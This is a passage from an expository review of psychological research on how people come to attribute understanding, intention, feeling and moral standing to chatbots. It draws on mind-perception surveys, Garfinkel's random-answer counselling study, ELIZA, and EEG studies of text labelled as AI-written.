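# How people move from "it understands" to "it intends", "it feels" and "it deserves moral standing"

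## The four judgements and how psychologists measure them

People attribute mental lives to pets, gods, storms, cars and, lately, computer programs that answer in fluent sentences. The usual name for this habit is anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as attributing human-like properties, including mental states, to non-human entities. Psychologists also use a broader term, mind perception, for how people judge what sort of mind a thing or another person has. Both terms concern the person who judges, which is a separate matter from whether a program really understands or feels. In *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, Chella (2026) recommends keeping two separate profiles of evidence, one about the system and one about how people respond to it.

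Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night that her sister gets her results tomorrow and that she cannot sleep. The chatbot replies: "Waiting can be worse than knowing. I'll keep you company for a while. I am worried about you." (Chella uses the last sentence as an example of something an elder-care robot might say.) The woman might conclude that the chatbot understood her situation, that it is trying to comfort her, that it feels uneasy itself, or that she would owe it an apology if she swore at it. She might draw only one of these conclusions, or none.

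In this report, the source is whatever she takes to have produced the words, whether a human, a program, a robot or an unknown author. An attribution is her judgement, right or wrong, that the source has some mental state, capacity or moral status. A cue is any feature of the output, the behaviour or the situation that changes what she attributes, such as the word "worried" or the speed of the reply. Ordinary grammar may also be a cue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that writing that ChatGPT "says" something already puts the program in the place of a speaker.

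Attributed understanding is the judgement that the source grasps what someone said and what it is about. The woman mentioned only "results", but the reply suits a medical test better than a school exam, and she may take that as a sign that the source worked out which she meant. Attributed intention adds the judgement that the source chose its words for a purpose, such as calming her or keeping her on the app. Attributed feeling adds that the source has experiences of its own, so that its worry is unpleasant to it, as hers is to her. Attributed moral standing adds that other people should consider the source's interests for its own sake, and that insulting or deleting it could wrong the source and not only its owner.

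Understanding, intention and feeling are judgements about what the source is like, while moral standing is a judgement about how others ought to treat it. Judging moral standing from a list of capacities also requires a view about which capacities matter. Moral standing differs from responsibility too, since someone may blame a source for a cruel remark without thinking that anyone could be cruel to it.

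### Why the order is a hypothesis

Logic only partly supports treating the four judgements as a sequence in which each builds on the one before. Intention does seem to require some understanding, since it is hard to hold that a source is trying to comfort a frightened person and also that it has no idea she is frightened. But feeling does not seem to require either understanding or intention.

People can attribute feelings to something without attributing much understanding to it, and newborn babies are the obvious example. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025) asked 304 US adults to rate the mental capacities of children at 13 ages, from birth to five years, on a scale from 0 to 100. Newborns averaged 86 for bodily sensations such as hunger and pain, 56 for negative feelings such as distress, and 8 for a group of capacities that included reasoning,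 planning and self-control. People judge a pocket calculator the opposite way, relying on its arithmetic without supposing that it feels pain.

Attributions can also spread from a later step of the staircase to an earlier one. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, invented an artificial assistant named Corion and varied what people read about it. In an experiment with 254 US adults, those who read that Corion set its own goals and acted independently rated its capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher, out of 100, than those who read that it could not turn itself on. In another with 256 adults, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. Beliefs about feeling therefore affected beliefs about self-direction at least as much as the reverse. The wording may have contributed to the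 higher sentience ratings, since the autonomous Corion stops doing sums to read about wind and heat, which a reader could well take for curiosity. Still, the results count against treating the staircase as the only route, and a correlation among the four judgements is not enough to show that people often climb it in order.

### Agency and experience

Much of the measurement in this field goes back to one online study, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Respondents compared 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, a sociable robot named Kismet, and themselves. Each of 18 surveys covered a single capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, and respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a five-point scale. Six further surveys asked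 for personal judgements, such as which of two characters it would be more painful to harm. The analysis drew on 2,399 completed surveys.

Gray and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each character and used a form of factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain which capacities rose and fell together across the 13 characters. They found two. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God was rated high in agency and low in experience. People were more reluctant to harm characters rated higher in experience, and more ready to punish characters rated higher in agency.

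The famous split between experience and agency is less sharp than its reputation suggests. Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and agency for 8 per cent, but those figures match the factors before rotation, a routine step that redistributes variance to make factors easier to read. Squaring and adding the loadings in their supplementary table gives each factor about 48 per cent. (A loading measures how closely an item follows a factor, with 1 as a perfect match.) The lopsided figures before rotation mean that the characters differed mostly in how much mind people saw in them, and only slightly in what kind.

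Several items also loaded almost equally on both factors. Consciousness loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Thought, which is about the closest item to understanding in the survey, loaded 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience. Planning, the closest item to intention, loaded more clearly on agency, at 0.82 compared with 0.55 on experience.

### Two dimensions, three, or five

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, accept that experience and agency describe how people rank different beings. But they object that the survey did not require respondents to consider how mental capacities relate to each other. A respondent who spends a whole session on joy compares frogs with babies, but never joy with pain. People could therefore rank the characters similarly for joy and pain without regarding the two as closely related.

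Weisman and colleagues therefore reversed the task. Each of 405 people judged either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). The researchers chose beetles and robots because people disagree about what they can do, and that disagreement helps show which capacities people attribute together. Three factors emerged, and they appeared again in a replication, in a study where each person judged the beetle and the robot side by side, and in a study of 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human. The body factor included hunger, pain and tiredness. The heart factor included embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also telling right from wrong and self-restraint. The mind factor included memory, sight, hearing and making choices. Each factor combined some capacities for experience with some for agency.

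The same researchers also repeated the 2007 survey using its original method and again found experience and agency, even with all 40 capacities instead of the original 18. The disagreement is therefore hard to attribute to error on either side. The structure depends on whether a study compares beings or capacities, and people presumably need to make both kinds of comparison.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but with different contents. In the first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a city council and a large company, on 28 capacities. Affect included hunger, pain, anger and joy; moral and mental regulation included values, obligations, deliberating and choosing; and reality interaction included perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. On this account, the earlier agency dimension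 combined moral and mental regulation with reality interaction, which had a correlation of 0.42 when the analysis allowed the factors to correlate.

Malle's number of factors also varied. When he asked people which capacities they would like a robot to have, affect split into negative and positive feelings, and moral cognition split from social cognition, making five factors. His preferred statistical test, which keeps only factors larger than those shuffled data would produce, still indicated three for that group, but he couldn't interpret those three and chose the five. He then built a 20-item questionnaire that researchers can score as three factors or five. The number can change even when the questions are nearly the same. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot on the 2007 capacities, minus pain, first produced three factors,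 and produced two only after the researchers fixed the number at two.

This matters for any claim that one attribution leads to another, because the two must be separate judgements. If people treat thinking and planning as one thing, a fluent reply that raises ratings of both has not moved anyone from understanding to intention, because both ratings measure the same judgement. An older three-way division fits the idea of such a progression better. Malle recounts that Kozak, Marsh and Wegner (2006) found separate factors for emotion, intention and cognition using just ten items. If that is right, understanding and intention are at least distinct enough that attributing one could lead people to attribute the other.

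The wording of an item can also determine whether a study finds a link between understanding and intention. Among the 40 capacities that Weisman and colleagues used, "working toward a goal" belonged with the mind factor in all four studies, while "having intentions" leaned towards the body factor in three and spread almost evenly over body, heart and mind in the fourth. Neither their list nor the 2007 list has an item for grasping what a sentence means, which is what a reader of chatbot text would judge first.

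The factor analyses also don't show the order in which people make these judgements. The 2007 survey correlated ratings across 13 characters, while the later studies correlated them across respondents. Many of those respondents judged different targets, so part of each correlation reflects differences between the targets, such as a beetle and a robot. None of the analyses follows one person from one judgement to the next. It is safer to measure each judgement with its own questions and to distrust any single score for "mind", which would hide differences like the one reported in *Optimus Primed*, a study of how ideas about robots relate to judgements of real ones. People whose idea of a robot included "programming" credited robots with more reality interaction and less affect.

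Researchers who study chatbots sometimes work outside this tradition. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 conversations by warmth, competence and empathy. Those terms describe the impression a chatbot makes, but a high competence rating doesn't show whether the rater thinks the chatbot understands anything or merely gets things right.

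### Asking people, and watching them

All these questionnaires are explicit measures, which means they ask people what they believe. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* is a more specialised one that contrasts a mechanical description of a robot's behaviour with one in terms of mental states. Its stated weakness is that it assumes the two descriptions are opposites, when a person might hold both. Indirect measures instead infer people's attributions from their response speed, brain responses or behaviour.

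Explicit and indirect measures do not always agree. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at fairs, shops and other public places, who explicitly rated AI in general at 4.2 out of 7 for agency but only 2.3 for experience. Banks and Li also review other researchers' experiments, in which most indirect signs of mind perception, such as how people predict a robot's behaviour, did not match what the same people said when asked. Neither measure necessarily reveals what people truly believe. Someone may thank a chatbot out of polite habit, and someone else may deny on a questionnaire that it has a mind because that sounds like the sensible answer.

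### Four influences on an attribution

An attribution is automatic to the extent that it arises without intention, quickly, with little effort or despite an attempt to stop it. The evidence would be people attributing a mind to a source unprompted, under time pressure, while doing another task, or while trying not to. An attribution is culturally learned if it depends on what a person has absorbed from language, stories, upbringing or use of such machines. People with different histories would then interpret the same reply differently, a possibility Weisman has since studied across several cultures. An attribution is motivated if it shifts with what the person making it wants or needs to be true. The evidence would be an attribution that changes when an experimenter alters that want or need and keeps the reply the same. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) describes two such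 motives, the wish for company and the wish for mastery. An attribution is sensitive to provenance labels (statements of origin such as "written by a human" or "generated by AI") if people make different attributions to identical words under different labels, whether or not the labels are true.

The features of automaticity do not always occur together. A practised driver changes gear with hardly any effort, yet means to do it and can stop. A reader who sees the word "red" in green ink reads it without meaning to and finds it difficult not to. The woman with the chatbot may immediately hear kindness in the reply without meaning to, then lose that impression when she reminds herself what wrote it. Her response would be fast and unintended but controllable. An experiment with a short time limit tests speed, not whether people could resist the attribution if they tried. Pauketat and colleagues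 separate an unconscious social response to computers from anthropomorphism, which they treat as intentional. However, an attribution can be conscious without being intentional.

The four influences can also act together. A provenance label, for example, can only work on people who have learned something about what machines are like, and a lonely reader may give it less weight than a contented one. Fast, effortless attribution is no evidence that the tendency is inborn. Reading is a cultural skill that takes years to learn, yet fluent adults can't help reading the words they see. People may likewise have learned to sense someone behind fluent sentences, after a lifetime in which every fluent sentence came from a person.

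## From coherent words to understanding

Most sentences leave out much of what they convey, and readers fill in the rest by assuming that whoever produced them meant something. The woman writing to the chatbot already knew which results her sister was waiting for, and she read the reply with that in mind. Her interpretation is partly her own work, but it is easy to experience it as something the chatbot grasped. She then treats it as evidence that the chatbot understood her.

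Finding meaning in words is a separate judgement from crediting their source with understanding, and readers can find meaning that nobody put there. Miall (2003), reviewing Gibbs's *Intentions in the Experience of Meaning*, repeats Amy Tan's story about a master's thesis on her novel *The Joy Luck Club*. The student had counted 32 or 36 uses of the number four and linked them to four stages of a Buddhist philosophy. Tan had never heard of the philosophy and thought using the number so often was a flaw.

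### Random answers that made sense

Tan meant something by her novel, but the sociologist Garfinkel (1967), in *Common sense knowledge of social structures*, arranged a conversation in which the answers meant nothing. He invited ten undergraduates to a university psychiatry department to try what he described as a new way of getting advice. Each student explained a personal problem over an intercom to a supposed counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded what he made of it. Half the answers were yes and half were no, as ReviseSociology's *Ethnomethodology* (2024) explains, and their order had been taken in advance from a table of random numbers.

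None of the students had trouble completing the exchange, and they typically heard the answers as advice about their own situation. One Jewish student was worried about how his father felt about his dating a girl who was not Jewish. He asked whether he should keep seeing her if his father agreed only reluctantly. He expected a no, but the answer was yes. He supposed that the counsellor did not quite know what his father was like, rather than concluding that the answer was worthless. Other students waited for later answers to clarify earlier ones, or explained a contradiction by supposing that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime.

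Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. A person treats each remark as a sign of some underlying pattern, here the counsellor's view of the problem, and uses that pattern to interpret the next remark. It is hard to tell from the conversation alone that the assumed pattern is wrong, because the person can always take a bad answer as evidence of what the counsellor doesn't know yet. Several students suspected a trick, but according to Garfinkel, their suspicions tended to fade when the answers made good sense, especially if they also matched what the students already wanted to do.

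The students' questions supplied much of the meaning they found in the answers. A yes to a 40-word question about a father's feelings seems to confirm every detail in the question, so it sounds much more specific than it is. The students also had good reason to expect competence, since a university had told them they were talking to a counsellor and there really was a person at the other end. Garfinkel had no comparison group who received sincere answers, and he gave examples more than counts. His demonstration establishes that people can find random answers meaningful and credit their source with understanding, but not how often they would do so if they knew the source was a machine.

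### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that replied to typed messages by rearranging the user's words. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. If a user types "You are very helpful", ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords and applies a rule attached to the one the script ranks highest. It also swaps first- and second-person pronouns, which turns the sentence into "I are very helpful". The rule then separates "very helpful" from "I are" and adds it to the template "What makes you think I am", producing "What makes you think I am very helpful?"

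This procedure does not depend on what "helpful" means. If the user had typed "You are very purple", the same rule would have produced a question about what made the user think ELIZA was very purple. When ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because it let him avoid giving the program any knowledge of the world. In his 1966 article on ELIZA, he asked readers to imagine a patient who mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist who replies, "Tell me about boats." The patient would assume that the psychiatrist had some purpose in asking, not that he was ignorant about boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient and helps maintain the patient's sense of being heard and understood. His explanation is close to Garfinkel's, although he arrived at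 it by building a program.

Weizenbaum documented less about ELIZA's users than later retellings suggest. His 1966 article includes a sample conversation and reports that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but it doesn't give the number of people who tried it or describe what they thought it understood. The most famous story comes from his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room. In later retellings, she wants a "real conversation" with ELIZA or attributes human feelings to it. Weizenbaum reported only that she asked for privacy, which anyone might want when typing about personal matters in front of their boss. His claim that short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal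 people" was an interpretation of what he had seen, and he had not tested it.

The stories gave rise to the term "ELIZA effect". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as reading far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. He gave the trivial example of a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. The term now covers nearly any human trait that people see in a program, so one article may use it for understanding and another for affection.

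People can also keep a conversation going with a program without believing that it follows what they say. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed in 1984 that many ELIZA users avoided questions they knew would confuse it, which helped maintain the illusion that it could respond to them. People can even mistake a program for a person without crediting it with much understanding. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, found that judges took ELIZA for a human more often than they took GPT-3.5 for one, and some of them reasoned that ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI system.

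### The same comparison from a poet or a random program

*Authorial intentions and metaphor comprehension* (Gibbs, Kushner and Mills, 1991) reports three experiments that attributed the same words to two different sources, which neither Garfinkel nor Weizenbaum had done. The words were comparisons, which could be metaphorical ("A family album is like a museum"), literal ("An art gallery is like a museum") or anomalous ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). The researchers told participants either that famous twentieth-century poets had written the comparisons or that a computer program had generated them at random from a list of words.

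In the first experiment, participants rated both the metaphorical and the literal comparisons as more meaningful when they believed that poets, rather than a program, had written them. In the second, participants had to decide as fast as they could whether each comparison was meaningful. Those who believed that poets had written the comparisons accepted metaphors faster but were slower to reject anomalous comparisons. In the third, participants wrote down more interpretations for the supposed poets than for the supposed program.

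Gibbs and his colleagues concluded that people use an author's presumed intentions when they interpret a metaphor. This would explain the slow rejections, because someone who expects a poet to mean something may keep looking for sense in a line about a tortoise shell. But people who are simply readier to answer "meaningful" would also be quicker to say yes and slower to say no, without searching any harder. That readiness alone wouldn't produce the extra written interpretations, although respect for famous poets might make people put more effort into the task.

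The comparison also varied several things at once, because the poets were intentional, human, skilled and famous, and the program was none of these. Including a program described as choosing its words for a reason, or a person described as pulling words out of a hat, would have helped isolate the role of intention.

The experiments leave a bigger gap on the question of attributed understanding. Participants learned who the author was before they read anything, so the experiments measured how that belief affected the meaning they found. Someone reading a fluent chatbot reply may instead find meaning in the words first and then credit the source with understanding. Gibbs and his colleagues also didn't ask participants whether the poet or the program understood what a museum was. A participant could find five interpretations of a computer-generated metaphor and still be quite sure that the computer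 had no interpretation of its own.

The timing of this inference is also uncertain. Gibbs later argued that readers recover an author's intentions early in comprehension. Miall objects that faster decisions about human-authored statements don't show that readers make the inference within the first milliseconds or even seconds of reading. They also don't show whether the inference is obligatory or depends on the reader's goals, though Miall thinks it is more likely obligatory. He suggests that some wordings prompt the inference more than others. A narrator who describes visitors as "camped" around a room, where "sat" would do, conveys an attitude that the reader has to work out to follow the story.

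### Brain responses to a supposed machine author

Unlike ratings, electrical recordings from the scalp can track reading word by word. Researchers average the voltage over many trials to isolate the response to a particular kind of word. One response, the N400, is a negative shift in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word fits its context badly. Another, the P600, is a later positive shift that researchers associate with reworking a sentence after encountering a problem in it.

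Rao, Wu and Cai (2024), in *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies from an LLM versus human interlocutor*, gave Mandarin speakers sentences such as "Xiaoling set the moon and went to bed", with "moon" in place of "clock". Of the 58 people analysed in the full version of this first experiment, half believed a large language model had produced the sentences and half believed other participants had. To make the story convincing, the researchers had the first group chat with GPT-4 for about three minutes beforehand. A second experiment used grammatical errors, such as "Tomorrow Xiaoming has eaten a hamburger".

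The full report, *Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM* (2025), describes a smaller N400 and a larger P600 to nonsensical words when readers believed a model had written them. Grammatical errors also produced a larger P600 under the model label. Rao and her colleagues infer that readers expect language models to make errors of meaning but not of grammar. Inattention to machine text is a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced both responses to the nonsensical words.

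Among people who thought they were reading a language model's sentences, those who believed more strongly that such models have humanlike knowledge showed a larger N400 and a smaller P600 to the nonsensical words. Both responses were closer to those of people who thought they were reading human sentences. This is a correlation, but it links a belief about the source's knowledge to the reading of individual words. It also suggests that readers differ in how much they extend to machines the presumption of sense that Gibbs and his colleagues found for poets.

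Later results are mixed. Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, had 38 Czech speakers read two fairy-tale-like stories written by people, one labelled as human and the other as AI-generated. A quarter of the sentences ended in a word that made no sense, and these words evoked a smaller N400 in the story with the AI label. Filimonova, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the brain similarly process information from an AI vs. a human*, found no such difference when 29 people read Spanish statements, some of them false (for example, that dogs have black tongues). False statements evoked a larger N400 than true ones whether the icon shown beforehand indicated a human or an AI. The label did affect responses at the beginning of the sentence.

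Both are conference posters with small samples, and Filimonova and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The differences in design may also matter. An icon that changes from one sentence to the next may have less influence than a label on a whole story. People also make mistakes like the false claim about a dog's tongue, whereas setting the moon before bed is a stranger error that readers may more readily expect from a machine.

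In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) presented Mandarin puns as coming from either an AI companion or another person, and analysed data from 57 participants. One pun turned a familiar idiom about longing to go home into a statement about a turtle's heart shaped like an arrow. People found the jokes about equally funny under both labels, but the jokes attributed to the AI evoked a smaller N400 brain response, followed by a larger late response associated with emotion and evaluation. The researchers suggest that participants expected little of the AI and had to revise that view when the pun worked. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the AI understood its own joke.

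Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) come closest to asking people about understanding, in an experiment on irony reported in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*. They showed people short written exchanges, such as one in which someone reports eating fried chicken all day and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" Of the 59 people in the analysis, 30 believed that the replies came from a person and 29 that they came from an AI companion. After the brain recording, participants reviewed the exchanges. When they judged that a reply didn't match the statement before it, they classified it as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

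Given identical replies, the human group classified 842 as irony and 177 as misunderstandings, while the AI group classified 634 as irony and 455 as misunderstandings. Reading a mismatched reply as irony assumes that the speaker followed the conversation well enough to joke about it, and people were much less likely to assume this of an AI. Irony was still the most common classification in the AI group, so the AI label did not stop people from treating the source as having understood.

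Rao and colleagues caution that the scripted exchanges may have sounded slightly unnatural, and that people might have blamed an AI for that but been too polite to accuse a person of misunderstanding. Participants also answered the question after the reading, with "misunderstanding" already on the list of answers, so the results don't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted.

The classifications are better evidence than the scalp recordings of how much understanding readers attribute to the source. The P600 difference between ironic and literal replies was smaller for the supposed AI (0.35 microvolts) than for the supposed human (0.62 microvolts), and the researchers interpret this as a sign that people made less effort to recover an intended meaning. But within the AI group, the difference was also smaller among people who considered AI more trustworthy, and the researchers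 interpret this as a sign that trust made the meaning easier to recover. If a smaller difference can accompany either less or more confidence in the source, its size can't be used to measure how much understanding readers attribute.

Brain imaging results are similarly hard to interpret. In *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined brain regions that people use when thinking about other minds. As the irony researchers describe it, participants' ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a human, but a classifier could tell the two apart from activity in those regions. The chatbot and the human had produced different words, though, so the activity might reflect a difference in the text rather than a judgement that the chatbot understood less.

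### Whether fluency is evidence of thought

People who credit a fluent program with understanding are often accused of faulty reasoning. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, describe the mistake as assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is using language to accomplish things in the world. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think.

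Part of their case comes from neuroscience. The brain areas that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems, and some people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do both. The rest comes from language models, which by then wrote English with few grammatical errors but did unevenly on tasks that needed reasoning or a grasp of the situation. If skill with language can exist without these other abilities, a well-formed paragraph is much weaker evidence of them than of skill with language.

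The clinical cases support this less directly than they appear to, because they mainly show that thought can survive without language, while readers are inferring thought from language. The evidence against that inference would be a source that writes fluent, relevant sentences with little comprehension, and until recently few readers had come across one. Throughout nearly all of history, a stranger who gave apt answers to unexpected questions did understand the questions. It would be odd to call the inference a fallacy, since people learned it from experience and it had been right thousands of times.

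Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. The odds that a source understands, after a reply, equal the odds before it multiplied by the chance of getting that reply from a source that understands, divided by the chance of getting it from one that doesn't. Garfinkel's random yes was equally likely whether or not anyone understood the question, so the ratio of those chances was 1 and the students learned nothing from the answer. A person in 1966 who had never seen a machine produce a sentence would reasonably have thought that a source without understanding had only a tiny chance of giving almost any grammatical reply, and would have been wrong about ELIZA because they didn't know the trick. Training a program on an enormous quantity of human writing is another way to get fluent sentences, so it raises the chance of fluency without understanding, and Mahowald and colleagues are right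 that readers' habits have not necessarily caught up.

But they were writing about models that often failed at tasks other than grammar, and newer models solve difficult mathematics problems and write working software. That makes it harder to dismiss someone who says a model understood her question, at least if she means that it identified the right problem and handled it correctly. But this evidence comes from checking the answer, and a correct answer in clumsy prose would provide it just as well. A model's wrong answers are usually as well written as its right ones, so fluency is of little use for telling which of its replies to believe, although it may once have helped people tell who knew a subject and who didn't.

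A better test is to change a detail and see whether the reply changes to fit. If the woman with the chatbot mentioned that her sister was waiting for the results of a driving test, a source that had understood her would drop the solemn tone and perhaps ask how the drive went. ELIZA would have rearranged her sentence and repeated it back to her, and Garfinkel's counsellor would have read out the next yes or no on the list.

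## From understanding to intention

People can believe that a chatbot understands them without believing that it wants anything. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine taking moral dilemmas to a chatbot and rate it. Those who thought it more humanlike or more alive were more likely to see it as acting autonomously and on purpose, but those who thought it more intelligent were not significantly more likely to do so. The link with seeming alive may come partly from the definitions, since the researchers describe something that seems alive as acting from its own volition, which is close to what they mean by agency. The findings are also only correlations, but they suggest that seeming intelligent is not enough to make a chatbot seem to have purposes.

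### What "it's trying to" can mean

Suppose the woman with the chatbot says goodnight three times, and each time it replies with another question about her sister. She says it is trying to keep her talking. She might mean that assuming this goal is a good way to predict its next reply, that it really has the goal, or that it kept her up on purpose and deserves blame.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. In his description, quoted in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019), you treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on knowing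 what the thing was built to do. A driver takes the design stance when she expects the brake pedal to slow the car. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer assumes that it means to win. As Eisenkoeck (2019) explains in a thesis on judgements of intention, this assumption rules out most of the computer's possible moves without anyone having to study its code.

For most people, treating a computer as if it wants to win is different from believing that it does. Marchesi and colleagues allow that someone might treat a robot as if it had mental states without believing that it has them. Dennett saw much less of a gap, because he held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, it thereby has them.

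Blame usually depends on more than having a goal. A cat that knocks over a glass to get at some fish clearly has a goal, but few people think it has wronged the owner of the glass. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) lists some of the factors that earlier research has found to matter: whether the culprit could have acted differently, foresaw the result, and broke a norm intentionally.

People can easily slide from predicting what a chatbot will do to blaming it, because a sentence like "it's trying to keep me talking" can do both. The woman guesses that the chatbot will ask another question, and it does. Her guess would have been just as good if a company had trained the program on the conversations that users kept up longest, and nothing in the program represented her bedtime or the harm of missing it. Each correct guess makes the sentence seem better supported, and by the third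 she may be angry with the chatbot. But she still hasn't learned whether it foresaw that she would be tired or could have let her go.

People seem to distinguish between acting to meet goals, having intentions and having desires when a questionnaire asks about each separately. In *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, Shank and Gott (2019) report two surveys from 2018 in which US residents described an encounter with an AI and rated the AI from 1 to 5. "Can act in order to meet its goals" averaged 3.2 in one survey and 3.6 in the other, "has intentions" averaged 2.5 and 3.0, and "has desires" averaged 1.7 and 2.3. Some respondents may have taken "its goals" to mean the goals its makers gave it.

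### Movement, detours and replies

Much of the evidence on what makes something look purposeful comes from studies of moving shapes without faces or speech. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people, and many told a story about a fight or a pursuit.

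The film shows how readily people describe movement in terms of goals, but not which movements prompt them to do so, because the shapes start moving by themselves, change direction, go round walls and react to each other, all within a few minutes. A story is also the most convenient way to write down what happened. A student who called the large triangle a bully summarized the action well, but the word doesn't suggest that she wanted the triangle punished.

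Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The psychophysics of chasing*, isolated one of these cues, the directness of the pursuer's approach. They asked people to detect whether one disc, the "wolf", was pursuing another, the "sheep", among discs that moved at random. The answers could be marked right or wrong, unlike a description such as "the triangle is a bully". People found the wolf easily when it headed almost straight for the sheep, but often missed it when its heading strayed further, even though it was still closing in. This is good evidence that people perceive chasing and do not merely make up a story afterwards. But a heat-seeking missile also chases, so people can see a chase without believing that the pursuer wants anything.

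Going round an obstacle is a stronger sign of a goal, because the path changes and the destination stays the same. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed infants a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle, then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the circle made its old jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was the new movement. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the sensible route.

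Self-started motion is a weaker cue by itself. A ball that starts rolling untouched looks more alive than one hit by another ball, but it might be on a slope. A chatbot has no body, so the nearest equivalent would be an unprompted message.

A chatbot mostly offers contingent replies, meaning that its behaviour depends on what the other party has just done. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) introduced 12-month-olds to an unfamiliar furry object. If it had beeped and flashed in response to the infants' behaviour, they later turned to look where it turned, even when it had no face. They did not when it had neither a face nor contingent responses. *Contingency is not enough* (Beier and Carey, 2014) qualified this finding. Infants and adults watched an object respond to another person, and whether they took it for an agent depended on the social context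 of the exchange as well as the pattern of responses. Someone watching a friend chat with a program may likewise be influenced by how the friend treats it.

Surprise may also prompt people to look for a purpose. In Shank and Gott's first survey, respondents chose one of four kinds of encounter to describe. The most common choice, made by 63 of the 159, was an AI doing something unexpected or surprising. That could mean people start wondering what a machine is trying to do when it stops behaving as they expected, perhaps because they want to predict it better. But surprising events are also easier to remember, and the survey did not assign respondents to surprising or unsurprising encounters.

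### Whether "on purpose" is the default

Psychologists often describe this kind of attribution as automatic. In *Robots As Intentional Agents*, Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017) call mind perception highly automatic and cite evidence that people can tell intentional agents from other things within a few hundred milliseconds. But they also write that people might not automatically attribute internal states to artificial agents, whose status is ambiguous. These claims are compatible if the fast process only sorts what people see, such as telling a face from an object. Inferring what an agent intends is a separate task and could take longer.

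*It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) makes the boldest claim, that people judge every human action to be intentional by default and need extra thought to see it as an accident. Participants read sentences such as "She broke the vase" and decided whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. Half had 2.4 seconds per sentence and half had 5 seconds. For acts that are usually accidental but could be deliberate, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22 per cent of the time and the other group 15 per cent. In two further studies, people asked for spontaneous descriptions tended to describe even these acts as intentional, and people who had judged sentences for intention remembered more of the accidental ones than people who had judged them for pleasantness. Rosset took the better memory as a sign of extra processing.

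The difference fits the theory, but 22 per cent is low for a default. Even when hurried, people judged nearly four in five of these acts to be accidents, so if they first thought "on purpose" each time, they usually corrected themselves within 2.4 seconds.

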